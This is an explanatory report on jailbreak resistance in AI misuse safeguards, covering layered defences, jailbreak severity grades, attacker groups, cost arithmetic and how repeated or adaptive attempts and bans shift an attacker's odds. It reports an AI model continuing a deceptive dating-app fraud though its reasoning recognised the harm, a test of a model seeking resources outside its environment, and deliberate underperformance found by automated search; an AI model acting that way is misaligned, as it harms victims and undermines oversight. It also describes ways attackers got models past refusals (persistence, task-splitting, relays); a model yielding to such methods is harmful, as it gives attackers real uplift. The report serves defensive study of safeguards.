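# Jailbreak resistance as a requirement for AI misuse safeguards

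## What are misuse safeguards, and what counts as a jailbreak?

Misuse safeguards are the measures AI developers use to keep people from getting seriously harmful help from an AI model, such as working code for a cyberattack or guidance on making a biological weapon. They are needed because the models are so general. A system that can debug a company's software or explain why a laboratory experiment failed has much of the knowledge an attacker would want. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced models, defines the term slightly more narrowly, as "technical interventions" that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. Organisational measures, such as vetting customers, also belong under the term because developers use them to decide which technical barriers each user faces.

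A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Because jailbreaks are possible, safeguards must hold against people who adapt and persist, not only against casual requests. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, includes this requirement in its own policy, which its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) quotes as saying that safeguards must be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question." A model that handles casual requests safely can still fail under attack. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, measures the difference between a model's safety in normal use and its safety under attack, which its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* calls the "Resilience Gap".

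A standard of this kind also needs a defined attacker. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers turn a rule for users ("users are not allowed to use the model for cyberattacks") into a requirement on the system ("safeguards must prevent users from doing so"), then specify which attackers they have in mind and what they assume about them. Without this, the requirement is hard to test, because almost any safeguard will stop some attackers.

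### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks a model to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for a hospital's booking system. Developers of the most capable models rely on a combination of safeguards to block such requests, an approach they call defence in depth. This section uses Anthropic's models as the example because the company has described its safeguards in some detail.

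Access control applies before a user makes any request. It determines who may use the model and with which safeguards switched on. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos 5 went only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Their September successors, introduced in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, keep the same split. Giving vetted users a version with fewer safeguards is usually called trusted access. Exemptions can be partial. Under the 2025 scheme, Anthropic lifted particular classifier blocks for a vetted customer, kept monitoring that customer's use, and reserved the right to switch the blocks back on.

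Our user has an ordinary account, so an input classifier checks the request next. A classifier is a separate AI system, or a small detector inside the model, that flags or blocks harmful requests and answers. A flagged request may go to a weaker model instead of being refused. At launch, Fable 5 automatically passed flagged requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model that Axios reported could not complete the high-risk ones.

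If the classifier misses the request, the next safeguard is the model's refusal training. Developers train the model to decline malicious requests, so that it refuses to write the exploit even with no outside filter in place. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) describes refusal training as a widely adopted defence against misuse, and it is the one most users have encountered.

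If the model starts to comply anyway, an output classifier checks the answer. In a plan published in October 2024 and still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes a classifier that updates its score as the model generates each fragment of text, rather than waiting for the complete answer. This lets it stop a harmful reply partway through and shortens the wait for ordinary users.

The last layer is offline monitoring, which searches stored conversations for misuse that the live filters missed. Since nobody is waiting for an answer, these monitors can use more computing power, and Anthropic reports that they perform better than the real-time classifiers as a result. They cannot stop an answer that has already gone out, but the developer can use them to discover jailbreaks, improve the classifiers, and identify accounts to ban. Monitoring requires stored records, and with Fable 5 the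 company began to require 30 days' retention of customer data, a change that Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* acknowledges caused real problems with customers.

To get a harmful answer to the hospital request, a user therefore has to get past two filters and the model's own training, and may still be banned soon afterward. A ban is useful even after a harmful answer has been given. Wang and colleagues point out that a developer who hosts a model can fix a weakness or remove a user at any time, so a realistic attacker has a limited number of attempts.

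However, Wang and colleagues also warn that adding an external classifier to the model's own training may bring no benefit if both fail on the same harmful requests. They want testers to examine each safeguard separately as well as the whole system. The full sequence of safeguards exists only where the developer runs the model on its own servers. With an open-weight model, whose internal parameters anyone can download, UK AISI found that basic techniques cheaply remove the refusal training, and that whoever runs the model can disable the external monitors.

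### Dual use, uplift and false positives

The hospital might have hired the user to test its security. Security testers write exploits as part of their job, and their request could match a criminal's word for word. A capability is dual-use when it serves both harmless and harmful ends. For example, a shop owner might ask a model to scan the shop's website code for weak points, and a thief with a copy of the code would ask for the same scan. Anthropic's mid-2026 description of Fable 5's cyber safeguards classes exploit development as high-risk dual use, where legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A filter that has only the text of a conversation often cannot determine either, which is much of the reason for access control.

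Uplift is what an attacker can do with the model beyond what other available tools already allow. A model that recites a fact from a school chemistry textbook gives no uplift, even if the fact looks alarming. The uplift from identical model behaviour can also change over time. The same Anthropic document illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbroken model that found it would have given an attacker a lot of uplift. A model that finds it today gives none, because every scanner detects it.

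Under this definition, a developer can accept that somebody got past its safeguards and still maintain that no harm could follow, because weaker models would have given the same answer. That may well be true, but it is also a convenient argument for the developer, and checking it requires running the same task on the other models.

A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. For example, in the weeks after Fable 5's launch, someone who asked it to explain their blood test results could have had the question diverted to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knowingly blocked almost all biology queries at launch so that people in other fields could use the model while researchers refined the filter. By August, Anthropic had narrowed the filter to let through many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results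 and school biology.

False positives can therefore be either errors or deliberate policy. Developers may set a classifier to block a range of requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. If the margin is wide enough, an attacker who gets the classifier to allow slightly more than intended still gains nothing dangerous.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

The safety margin is also the key to the distinction that Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) draws between three grades of jailbreak:

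- A minor jailbreak gets a blocked request through, but the request lies within the safety margin or, in some cases, in the ambiguous zone just past it. The answer is unlikely to help anyone do harm.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour that the developer did mean to prevent, and little else.
- A universal jailbreak unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours with one technique.

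Some tricks that make a model misbehave do not belong on this list. For example, users sometimes get a model to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it before a conversation. Anthropic does not treat this as a cybersecurity risk and publishes its own system prompts.

The grades are recent, and the first case they were applied to was contested. On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's statement that day divided jailbreaks only into universal and non-universal, and called this one potentially "narrow". By 30 June the company had the three-way scheme, and it graded every Fable 5 jailbreak reported so far as "minor". It based this on uplift, having found that several less capable models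 could identify the same vulnerabilities. The evidence fits the lower grade, but Anthropic created the scale and used it to grade jailbreaks of its own model, and it notes that the industry has no consensus on how to describe severity.

Evaluators worry most about universal jailbreaks because a harmful project needs many answers. Anthropic reached this view for chemical and biological weapons after consulting biosecurity specialists. It concluded that the processes involved demand knowledge and skill, often fail, and commonly have one or more steps where people get stuck. Most of the help a model could give would come through repeated exchanges over a long period. A single fact, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, is easy to find elsewhere, and Anthropic did not design its 2025 protections to block such facts, although they often do. Without a universal jailbreak, an attacker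 would have to find a new narrow one for each question, and every failed attempt would leave a trace for the monitors. Anthropic withheld its detailed scenarios to avoid encouraging attempts, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning against them.

A jailbreak that works on many kinds of requests can still be of little use, because some techniques make the model much worse at the task. An attacker gains little from long but unreliable answers. The best attacks largely avoid this problem. The universal jailbreaks that UK AISI developed in its own tests extracted forbidden information that was almost as accurate as what a comparable model without safeguards would have given.

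The argument that attackers need many answers is weaker for cyberattacks than for weapons work. A single answer can be enough for a cyberattack if it reveals a serious, previously unknown flaw in software that millions of people use. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks accounts for this by letting assessors raise the rating of a narrow or unreliable technique when a single output is dangerous by itself.

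"Universal" has no fixed threshold either. UK AISI applies the word to attacks that work across a range of malicious requests for a given model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison of several companies' models, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of attempts in at least one of the areas of misuse tested. By that rule, a technique that works very well for cyberattacks but fails completely for biology is universal, while one that succeeds half the time in every area is not. Both definitions concern breadth across requests, not across different companies' models. A developer's announcement that testers found no universal jailbreak therefore means little unless readers know which definition the testers used and how hard they looked.

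These testers are usually red-teamers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The term comes from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. UK AISI's staff, for instance, pose as attackers and try to extract answers that break the developer's rules. They use the same kinds of techniques as malicious users, but they have permission and handle the jailbreaks they find differently.

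### Neighbouring problems

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. The technical term for such an attack is *direct*, which *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) uses to distinguish it from attacks that arrive through outside content. In prompt injection, the second kind, a third party hides instructions in material that the model will process. For example, a user asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's email, one message contains hidden text telling the assistant to forward private files, and the assistant does so. The user is the victim here, so vetting or banning users would not have helped.

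A model can also act wrongly without anyone trying to make it. For example, Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 would try to use resources outside its test environment when its assigned task was impossible. Researchers treat such behaviour as a question of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers and users intend, and UK AISI likewise distinguishes it from human misuse. Prompt injection and misalignment need their own defences and fall outside the subject of misuse safeguards, which concerns people who want harmful help and are prepared to work for it.

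## Who tries to get past safeguards, and why does it pay?

Developers use threat modelling to decide which attackers their safeguards must withstand. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that company policies on cyber misuse mostly concern people with little hacking skill. The policies generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-funded groups, although the Forum accepts that those groups may be able to do the most harm.

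Different kinds of people try to get past safeguards, and the table below sorts them by motive. The entries for curious users and public jailbreakers rest more on judgement than the others, because published threat reports focus on serious crime and espionage.

| Group | Goal | Skill | Budget | Patience | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious users | See what the model will answer | Low; they copy published techniques | Almost nothing | Minutes | One ordinary account |
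| Public jailbreakers | Reputation, sometimes a reward | High at jailbreaking, often low in the harmful subject | Their own time | Days or weeks | Ordinary accounts, developers' reward programmes |
| Criminals | Money | Low to high | Whatever the proceeds justify; less with stolen accounts | As long as it pays | Own accounts, stolen accounts, resellers |
| Resellers | Fees from many buyers | Good at jailbreaking or at account fraud | Customers' payments | High, since lost access means lost income | Large pools of fake or stolen accounts |
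| Terrorist groups | More effective attacks | Low, with help from outside trainers | Laptops and subscriptions | High | Several shared accounts |
| State-backed teams | Intelligence, surveillance, weapons | From students to professional spies | Salaries and contracts | Months | Disguised locations, resellers, their own models |

An attacker's skill does not reliably show which group they belong to. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a lone political activist, several criminals and a state espionage team who all ran campaigns against many victims. Anthropic argues that even a year earlier, each campaign would have required many skilled operators. So even a developer that plans only for unskilled attackers cannot assume that their attacks will be crude.

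### Curiosity and reputation

Curious users mostly want to know whether a model will answer, and have little use for the answer. They tend to try a technique they saw online and give up if it fails. Public jailbreakers invent those techniques and gain recognition for breaking a well-known model.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that many jailbreakers publish on the social network X because developers' reward programmes would bind them to broad confidentiality agreements. They report that some people also publish in retaliation or to force a quick fix. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests safeguards, so both have a stake in better terms for outside researchers. Once a technique is published, anyone with a harmful purpose can use it for free until the developer blocks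 it.

Hackers can also turn a reputation for jailbreaking into a business. Aviatrix, a cloud security company, reports that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim began publishing jailbreak guides in March 2026 and by July had launched a commercial attack-testing product built on jailbroken models. Cyber Security News advises caution about the claim that the product used a modified set of Fable 5's instructions.

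### Extortion and fraud

The most recent detailed extortion cases come from Anthropic's September report. Anthropic banned several criminals it suspects of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from one technology provider and posted it on a public website to pressure the provider. One of them broke into a software company and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its business customers. In another break-in, the attackers went from one stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

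In a separate case, Anthropic reports that a Russian-speaking criminal who had been attacking hotel-booking and financial technology platforms took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim. The criminal sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the data, through extortion or a sale on criminal forums. Anthropic does not report that anyone paid. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates claimed to have collected smaller sums, $2,000 and $5,000, as rewards for reporting security flaws to two companies it was also extorting.

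Anthropic does not identify a jailbreak in these extortion cases. Much of the work the criminals gave Claude was dual-use, such as searching code for forgotten passwords or writing scripts to export a database. All of the work ran on Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, but this covers only what it detected on its own service.

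Fraud often needs no jailbreak. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a China-based studio had used Claude to run more than 4,700 fictitious people on a network of dating apps. Over two weeks they exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users, who paid for matches and messages believing they were talking to humans. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companionship app, and no single conversation revealed the charges or the deception. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but it continued anyway. Better jailbreak resistance would have done little to prevent this. Anthropic says it often catches such accounts through broader checks for account abuse.

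In August, Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) described a study by Talos, Cisco's security research group, of AI chat logs that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. The hackers ranged from beginners to experts, mostly used closed models (ones that run only on the developer's servers), and got past the safeguards easily. Talos did not depend on a developer to notice the misuse, so its study partly fills a gap in the companies' reports. However, the logs came from machines running tools such as Claude Code and Gemini, so closed models were always likely to dominate the sample.

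In a ransomware attack, a criminal disables a victim's systems or data and demands payment to restore them. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that a single hacker had used AI agents in such an attack to write the code, steal the data and negotiate with the victim. The case, which the security company Sysdig named JadePuffer, shows how much labour AI can save a criminal, but it is not in itself evidence of a jailbreak.

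In a case from May, the security company Trend Micro found that a Russian speaker had jailbroken Google's Gemini and used it to pose as an American military veteran to followers of the MAGA movement and the QAnon conspiracy theory. Trend Micro judged that he was more likely trying to get their cryptocurrency than to influence their votes. Security Boulevard's *Jailbroken Gemini AI Model Supercharged Russian-Speaker's Fraud Campaign* (2026) adds that he had worked mostly by hand from 2021 to 2025, and that his Telegram channel had reached more than 17,000 followers.

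Barton-Cooper and Gleave state that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. Trend Micro's finding supports this for one Russian-speaking fraudster, although a Russian speaker may not be Russian. Another frequently cited case, from OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), is weaker support. OpenAI banned accounts apparently linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups for trying to develop malicious software. The groups clearly wanted the model's help, but the bans do not show that they jailbroke it.

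The clearest account of persistence working concerns a hacker who was active from December 2025 to early January 2026. According to HEAL Security's summary of a Bloomberg report, Claude at first refused his requests on safety grounds but gave way after repeated persuasion. It then produced thousands of reports with ready-to-run attack scripts. When Claude reached its limits, the hacker turned to ChatGPT. Researchers at the security company Gambit analysed the conversation logs, which are better evidence of a real bypass than an inference from the finished attack.

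OpenAI's own fraud cases look more like the dating apps. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia, and its *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation and translation. A request to translate a friendly message seems harmless, which helps explain why OpenAI says in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it looks for patterns in what a user does instead of judging each exchange alone.

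The developers' reports are all biased because they contain only the misuse that somebody caught. Anthropic also says that it chose its cases for being notable and novel, and that they are not typical. Such reports are unlikely to include an attacker who gave up after ten refusals or one whom nobody noticed. They can show that a kind of misuse happens, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it happens or what share of attempts succeed.

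### The market for unlocked access

Criminals can buy jailbreaks instead of finding their own. Axios found underground marketplaces offering jailbroken models and AI-powered hacking services. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) describes criminals discussing alleged jailbreaks of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within a week of their release on 9 June. It also describes offers on Telegram of jailbreaks for older Claude models, though an advertisement does not prove that a jailbreak works.

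Some sellers hide the jailbreak inside a product. Google reports that a service called Xanthorox is marketed as an independent AI model but relies on jailbroken commercial ones. Its customers can get past those models' safeguards without needing to know how the jailbreak works. However, the models' developers can fix the jailbreak or ban the seller.

Judging by Anthropic's report, the trade in stolen access is larger. Businesses connect their software to a model with an API key, a password that charges usage to their account. A thief can resell the key or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense and under the owner's name. For example, a French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties and related organisations, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

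An attacker using a stolen key loses little when banned, because the account belongs to someone else and the attacker can move on to another. The key does not defeat refusal training or a classifier. Anthropic found that thieves sell keys through brokers to unauthorised resellers, who use each one until it stops working.

Buyers get cheated too. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to "Claude" that secretly ran on a different model, and stole its customers' Anthropic credentials. Distrust of sellers presumably limits what buyers will pay. There is little public evidence on prices, though, and even a genuine offer does not show how many people bought it.

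Resellers can also route their customers around refusals. In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers, many of them virologists, in countries where the company does not offer its models. The developer treated blocked requests as a problem for customers and built a system that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to close the relay networks, but the operator regained access within days. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. The case does show that people will pay an intermediary to deal with safeguards for them, and that the intermediary has a reason to keep trying after a ban.

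### Terrorist groups

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also refer to reports that Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in Nigeria, is training its members in jailbreaking. The claim comes from Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, who conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports her finding that foreign jihadists, some linked to Islamic State, trained selected commanders in person between 2023 and 2025. Around 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters attended one session. The trainers supplied laptops and taught commanders how to prompt and jailbreak the models.

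So the claim holds, but only a select few received the training. Juelich told AFP, in an interview carried by eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, that the factions had set up "dedicated units" to work with AI. Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the tools and passed their questions up. The units managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. When a model refused, they could ask the outside trainers for help, and when a developer blocked one account, they moved to another. None of this costs much, but it makes the group far more persistent than one person with one account would be. By contrast, DW describes extremists splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

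ADF Magazine quotes Juelich's finding that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards", and former members described getting help with explosives, which safeguards are supposed to block. Other requests would have been harmless from anyone else. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that one faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so fighters could clear defensive trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

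Juelich's evidence is testimony from former members of the group. She does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. She does not assess whether the same tactics would work against the latest safeguards. The group's use of AI remains conventional, although some former members expressed openness to mass-casualty weapons.

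### State-backed teams

States can pay people to work on a problem for months with no prospect of profit. Anthropic linked one set of accounts to Russian state espionage, on evidence consistent with public reporting about the group Midnight Blizzard. It found that the group's targets included more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operators had set up AI agents to check whether security products detected their malware and, if so, to rebuild it until it was no longer detected.

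Not all espionage operators are professionals. In another operation, whose sponsor Anthropic does not name, two of the Chinese-speaking operators were undergraduates. The team targeted about fifty organisations, and one of its automated searches found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in a single month.

Anthropic is unusually open about how its safeguards performed in some of the government surveillance cases. Claude refused to produce a weekly report for an actor it linked to Chinese municipal security, but the actor got past the refusal with further prompting, and Claude gave guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", such as interrogation or close monitoring. In another case in the same cluster, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention, so the actor didn't need to bypass anything.

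An Iranian operator building spying tools had mixed results with Claude, which refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests but did worse when he split the project into parts that each looked like ordinary web development. Claude never agreed to the harmful project as a whole, yet he got much of it built, so the case falls between a jailbreak and an innocent-looking request. He used free accounts, so money was no obstacle.

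A weapons cell in northern Yemen also divided up its work and concealed its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the cell's requests for help with missile guidance software. The cell then test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

### When does an attempt pay?

For someone seeking money, trying to get past a safeguard pays when the expected proceeds exceed the bypass cost, which is the time, skill, money and accounts needed to get a working jailbreak. If *p* is the chance that the crime succeeds, *V* is the proceeds if it does and *C* is the bypass cost, the attempt pays when *p* × *V* > *C*, so the break-even chance is *C* / *V*.

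Suppose a jailbreak takes six hours of an expert's time at $200 an hour, and the crime would bring in $50,000. The jailbreak costs $1,200, so the attempt breaks even if the crime has a 2.4% chance of success. If the expert sells the jailbreak to twenty criminals at cost, each pays $60 and breaks even with a 0.12% chance. These figures are illustrative, including the six hours, since the time testers need varies widely between models. The table also shows what happens if better safeguards make the work take ten times as long.

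| Illustrative case | Cost per criminal | Break-even chance for $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Six hours, one criminal | $1,200 | 2.4% |
| Six hours, shared by twenty | $60 | 0.12% |
| Sixty hours, one criminal | $12,000 | 24% |
| Sixty hours, shared by twenty | $600 | 1.2% |

A tenfold increase in the work needed for a jailbreak would deter many criminals acting alone. But if twenty of them share the cost, each pays half of what a lone criminal paid before the improvement. Resale can therefore undo much of the benefit of a stronger safeguard, unless the developer finds and fixes the jailbreak before many people buy it. Large payoffs have a similar effect. The Russian-speaking data thief sought $1.5 million, so a $1,200 bypass would break even with a 0.08% chance of getting that sum.

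Automation can also reduce the effort of finding a jailbreak. Anthropic describes an AI lab that sent Claude more than twelve thousand test requests, each with a different technique, to find out which would extract the model's hidden reasoning. Most failed, and the lab used the few that worked in a much larger campaign. The lab wanted training data, but a criminal could search for a jailbreak in the same way.

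The formula leaves out the seller's profit and the risks that a ban interrupts the crime halfway or that the criminal goes to prison. It also fits some groups badly. A terrorist group or an intelligence service does not need to recover its costs, and a public jailbreaker may consider the time worthwhile even if nobody pays for it.

A jailbreak is worth only what the model adds to a criminal's expected proceeds. Suppose a criminal already has a 5% chance of making $50,000 from a crime with a free tool, and a jailbroken model would raise that to 6%. The extra percentage point is worth $500, so paying $1,200 for the jailbreak would lose money on average, even though the crime itself is profitable. The criminal will use the free tool, which could be an open-weight model or a competitor's model with weaker safeguards.

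There is some evidence that attackers make this choice. Anthropic reports that employees of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, who were trying to copy Fable's cyber skills into their own model, switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. A researcher working on bird flu used only Anthropic's weakest models, and the company attributes this to the classifiers on its stronger ones. Both accounts come from Anthropic and reflect well on its newest safeguards, but they are consistent with outside research. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) found that criminals are adopting mainstream AI tools and trying to overcome their restrictions instead of building their own tools.

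## Why does blocking most attempts not stop a persistent attacker?

A safeguard that blocks 99.9% of harmful attempts will stop almost everyone who tries once, but it may not stop someone who tries a thousand times, because that person needs only one success. The percentage measures average-case protection, or how well the safeguard does across a typical set of attempts. A determined attacker is looking for the best attack anyone can find, and worst-case protection is how well the safeguard does against that attack.

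An average also depends on which attempts are counted. Wang and colleagues point out that testers who write one successful jailbreak and stop will report a 100% failure rate. If they also make 99 attempts that don't work, they will report 1%, although the model is just as vulnerable. Anthropic reported in June that a new classifier blocked the technique from Amazon's report on Fable 5 in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a modified version.

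Attackers can also choose where to attack, and they will pick the weaker environment whatever the average success rate across environments. VentureBeat reported that a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface instead, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Prompt injection is a different threat from jailbreaking, but the same problem arises with both.

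### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*, and if attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt works 0.1% of the time, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 5,000 attempts, the chance is about 99%. The chance after 1,000 attempts is not 100% because, although attackers average one success, some get two or three and others get none.

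Suppose the developer makes the safeguard ten times better, so that *p* falls to 0.01%. The chance of at least one success is now about 10% in 1,000 attempts and about 39% in 5,000. That is a large improvement against anyone who would give up by then, but an attacker who can make 50,000 attempts again has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Are the attempts really independent?

The formula assumes the same *p* for every attempt, but *p* varies across real attempts. Gray Swan, a security company, measures how often prompt injections succeed after one attempt and after several. The table compares its results with the formula's predictions from the single-attempt rate. The results are as reported in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

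| Model | Success in one attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's chances in every case, and for Opus 4.5 the gap widens as the number of attempts increases. A likely reason is that the single-attempt rate averages over very different cases. If one of ten harmful requests succeeds 47% of the time and the other nine never do, the average is 4.7%, but repeated attempts will never get an attacker more than one of the ten.

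Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in jailbreak data covering 159 harmful requests. For each individual request, the chance of success rose with repeated attempts much as the formula predicts. The average across requests rose more slowly because some requests had tiny success rates and needed a very large number of attempts. Llama 3 8B was an exception, since every request eventually succeeded against it.

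Testers can also underestimate the risk. If they try each request 100 times and apply the formula to each one separately, any request that failed all 100 times gets a *p* of zero and is predicted never to succeed. In one test on GPT-4.1-mini in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), this method predicted that 77% of requests would succeed within 1,000 attempts, but about 93% did. The paper's own method, which estimates how success rates vary across requests, was off by an average of 1.7 percentage points across all its tests, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Feng, Liu and colleagues also found that one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a single-attempt test can misidentify which attack is more dangerous over repeated attempts.

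Some requests seem to fail every time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, 10,000 times each, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, and to 74% at least once when asked 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%, so about 82% of the requests never got a harmful answer in 10,000 tries.

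Both results leave some uncertainty. Ten thousand failures in a row rule out a success rate above roughly 0.03% (with 95% confidence), but not a smaller one. In the other result, an automated judge decided which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, the same formula gives each request a 63% chance of at least one false alarm over 10,000 attempts.

### Learning from refusals

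Uneven success rates make repeated attempts less effective than the formula implies. Learning has the opposite effect, because *p* rises as the attacker uses each refusal to adjust the next attempt.

Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and the attacker learns enough to double that chance after every 100 failures. The chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is then about 96%, compared with 39% without learning. The doubling rate is hypothetical, and real progress would be less regular, but modest learning can clearly help an attacker as much as thousands of extra blind attempts.

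Developers can't easily withhold feedback about failed attempts. Anthropic notifies Fable 5 users when it blocks a request. Honest users need the notice to know why a weaker model answered, but an attacker can use it to tell that an attempt failed.

*Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested automated attacks on Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 using 7,826 harmful requests, with three judge models voting on every apparent success. Static attacks almost never worked, but the strongest adaptive attack succeeded on 11.5% of the requests put to Opus 4.8, or about 900. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero.

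Attackers' chances improve more abruptly when they share techniques. One person may need thousands of attempts to find a technique, but the next person who obtains it starts with a high chance of success. Attackers can also share their failures, which saves others from repeating them. A developer who measures only how long one isolated tester takes to find a jailbreak will miss both effects.

Automation lets an attacker make many attempts with little effort. A person making one attempt per minute would need almost 17 hours to make 1,000, while a program can make many at once. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a jailbreak a lower score for ease of use if it takes skilled prompting and many retries. The lower score is reasonable when a person has to do the retrying, but much less so when a script can do it.

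Programs can also decide what to try next. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared its automated search with manual expert testing on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model. With the same number of queries, the search found 47 weaknesses and the experts found 12. Many of these weaknesses involved misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deliberate underperformance, so the result is better evidence about searching in general than about jailbreaks for misuse.

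Defenders have the same tools as attackers and often far more computing power. OpenAI reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. It says it continues the search after release and retests its fixes. This should remove many of the weaknesses that a smaller search would find. Still, an attacker needs only one serious weakness that the developer has missed or failed to fix.

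### How bans change the sum

On a hosted model, an attacker can lose their account over failed attempts, so they may not have the unlimited tries assumed so far. OpenAI prohibits attempts to circumvent its safeguards, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that flag suspicious content and behaviour, which can lead to loss of access.

Let *d* be the chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban before the next one. An attempt succeeds with probability *p* and ends in a ban with probability (1 − *p*)*d*. Otherwise nothing has changed and the attacker tries again. Since the series can end only in a success or a ban, the chance that an account succeeds before it is lost is:

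*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

With *p* = 0.1% and *d* = 5%, this comes to 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.04995), or about 2%. An attacker who had a 99% chance of success with 5,000 unpunished attempts now has about a 2% chance with each account, and needs about 51 accounts on average. Some attackers will succeed with fewer, but a 95% chance of success requires 152 accounts.

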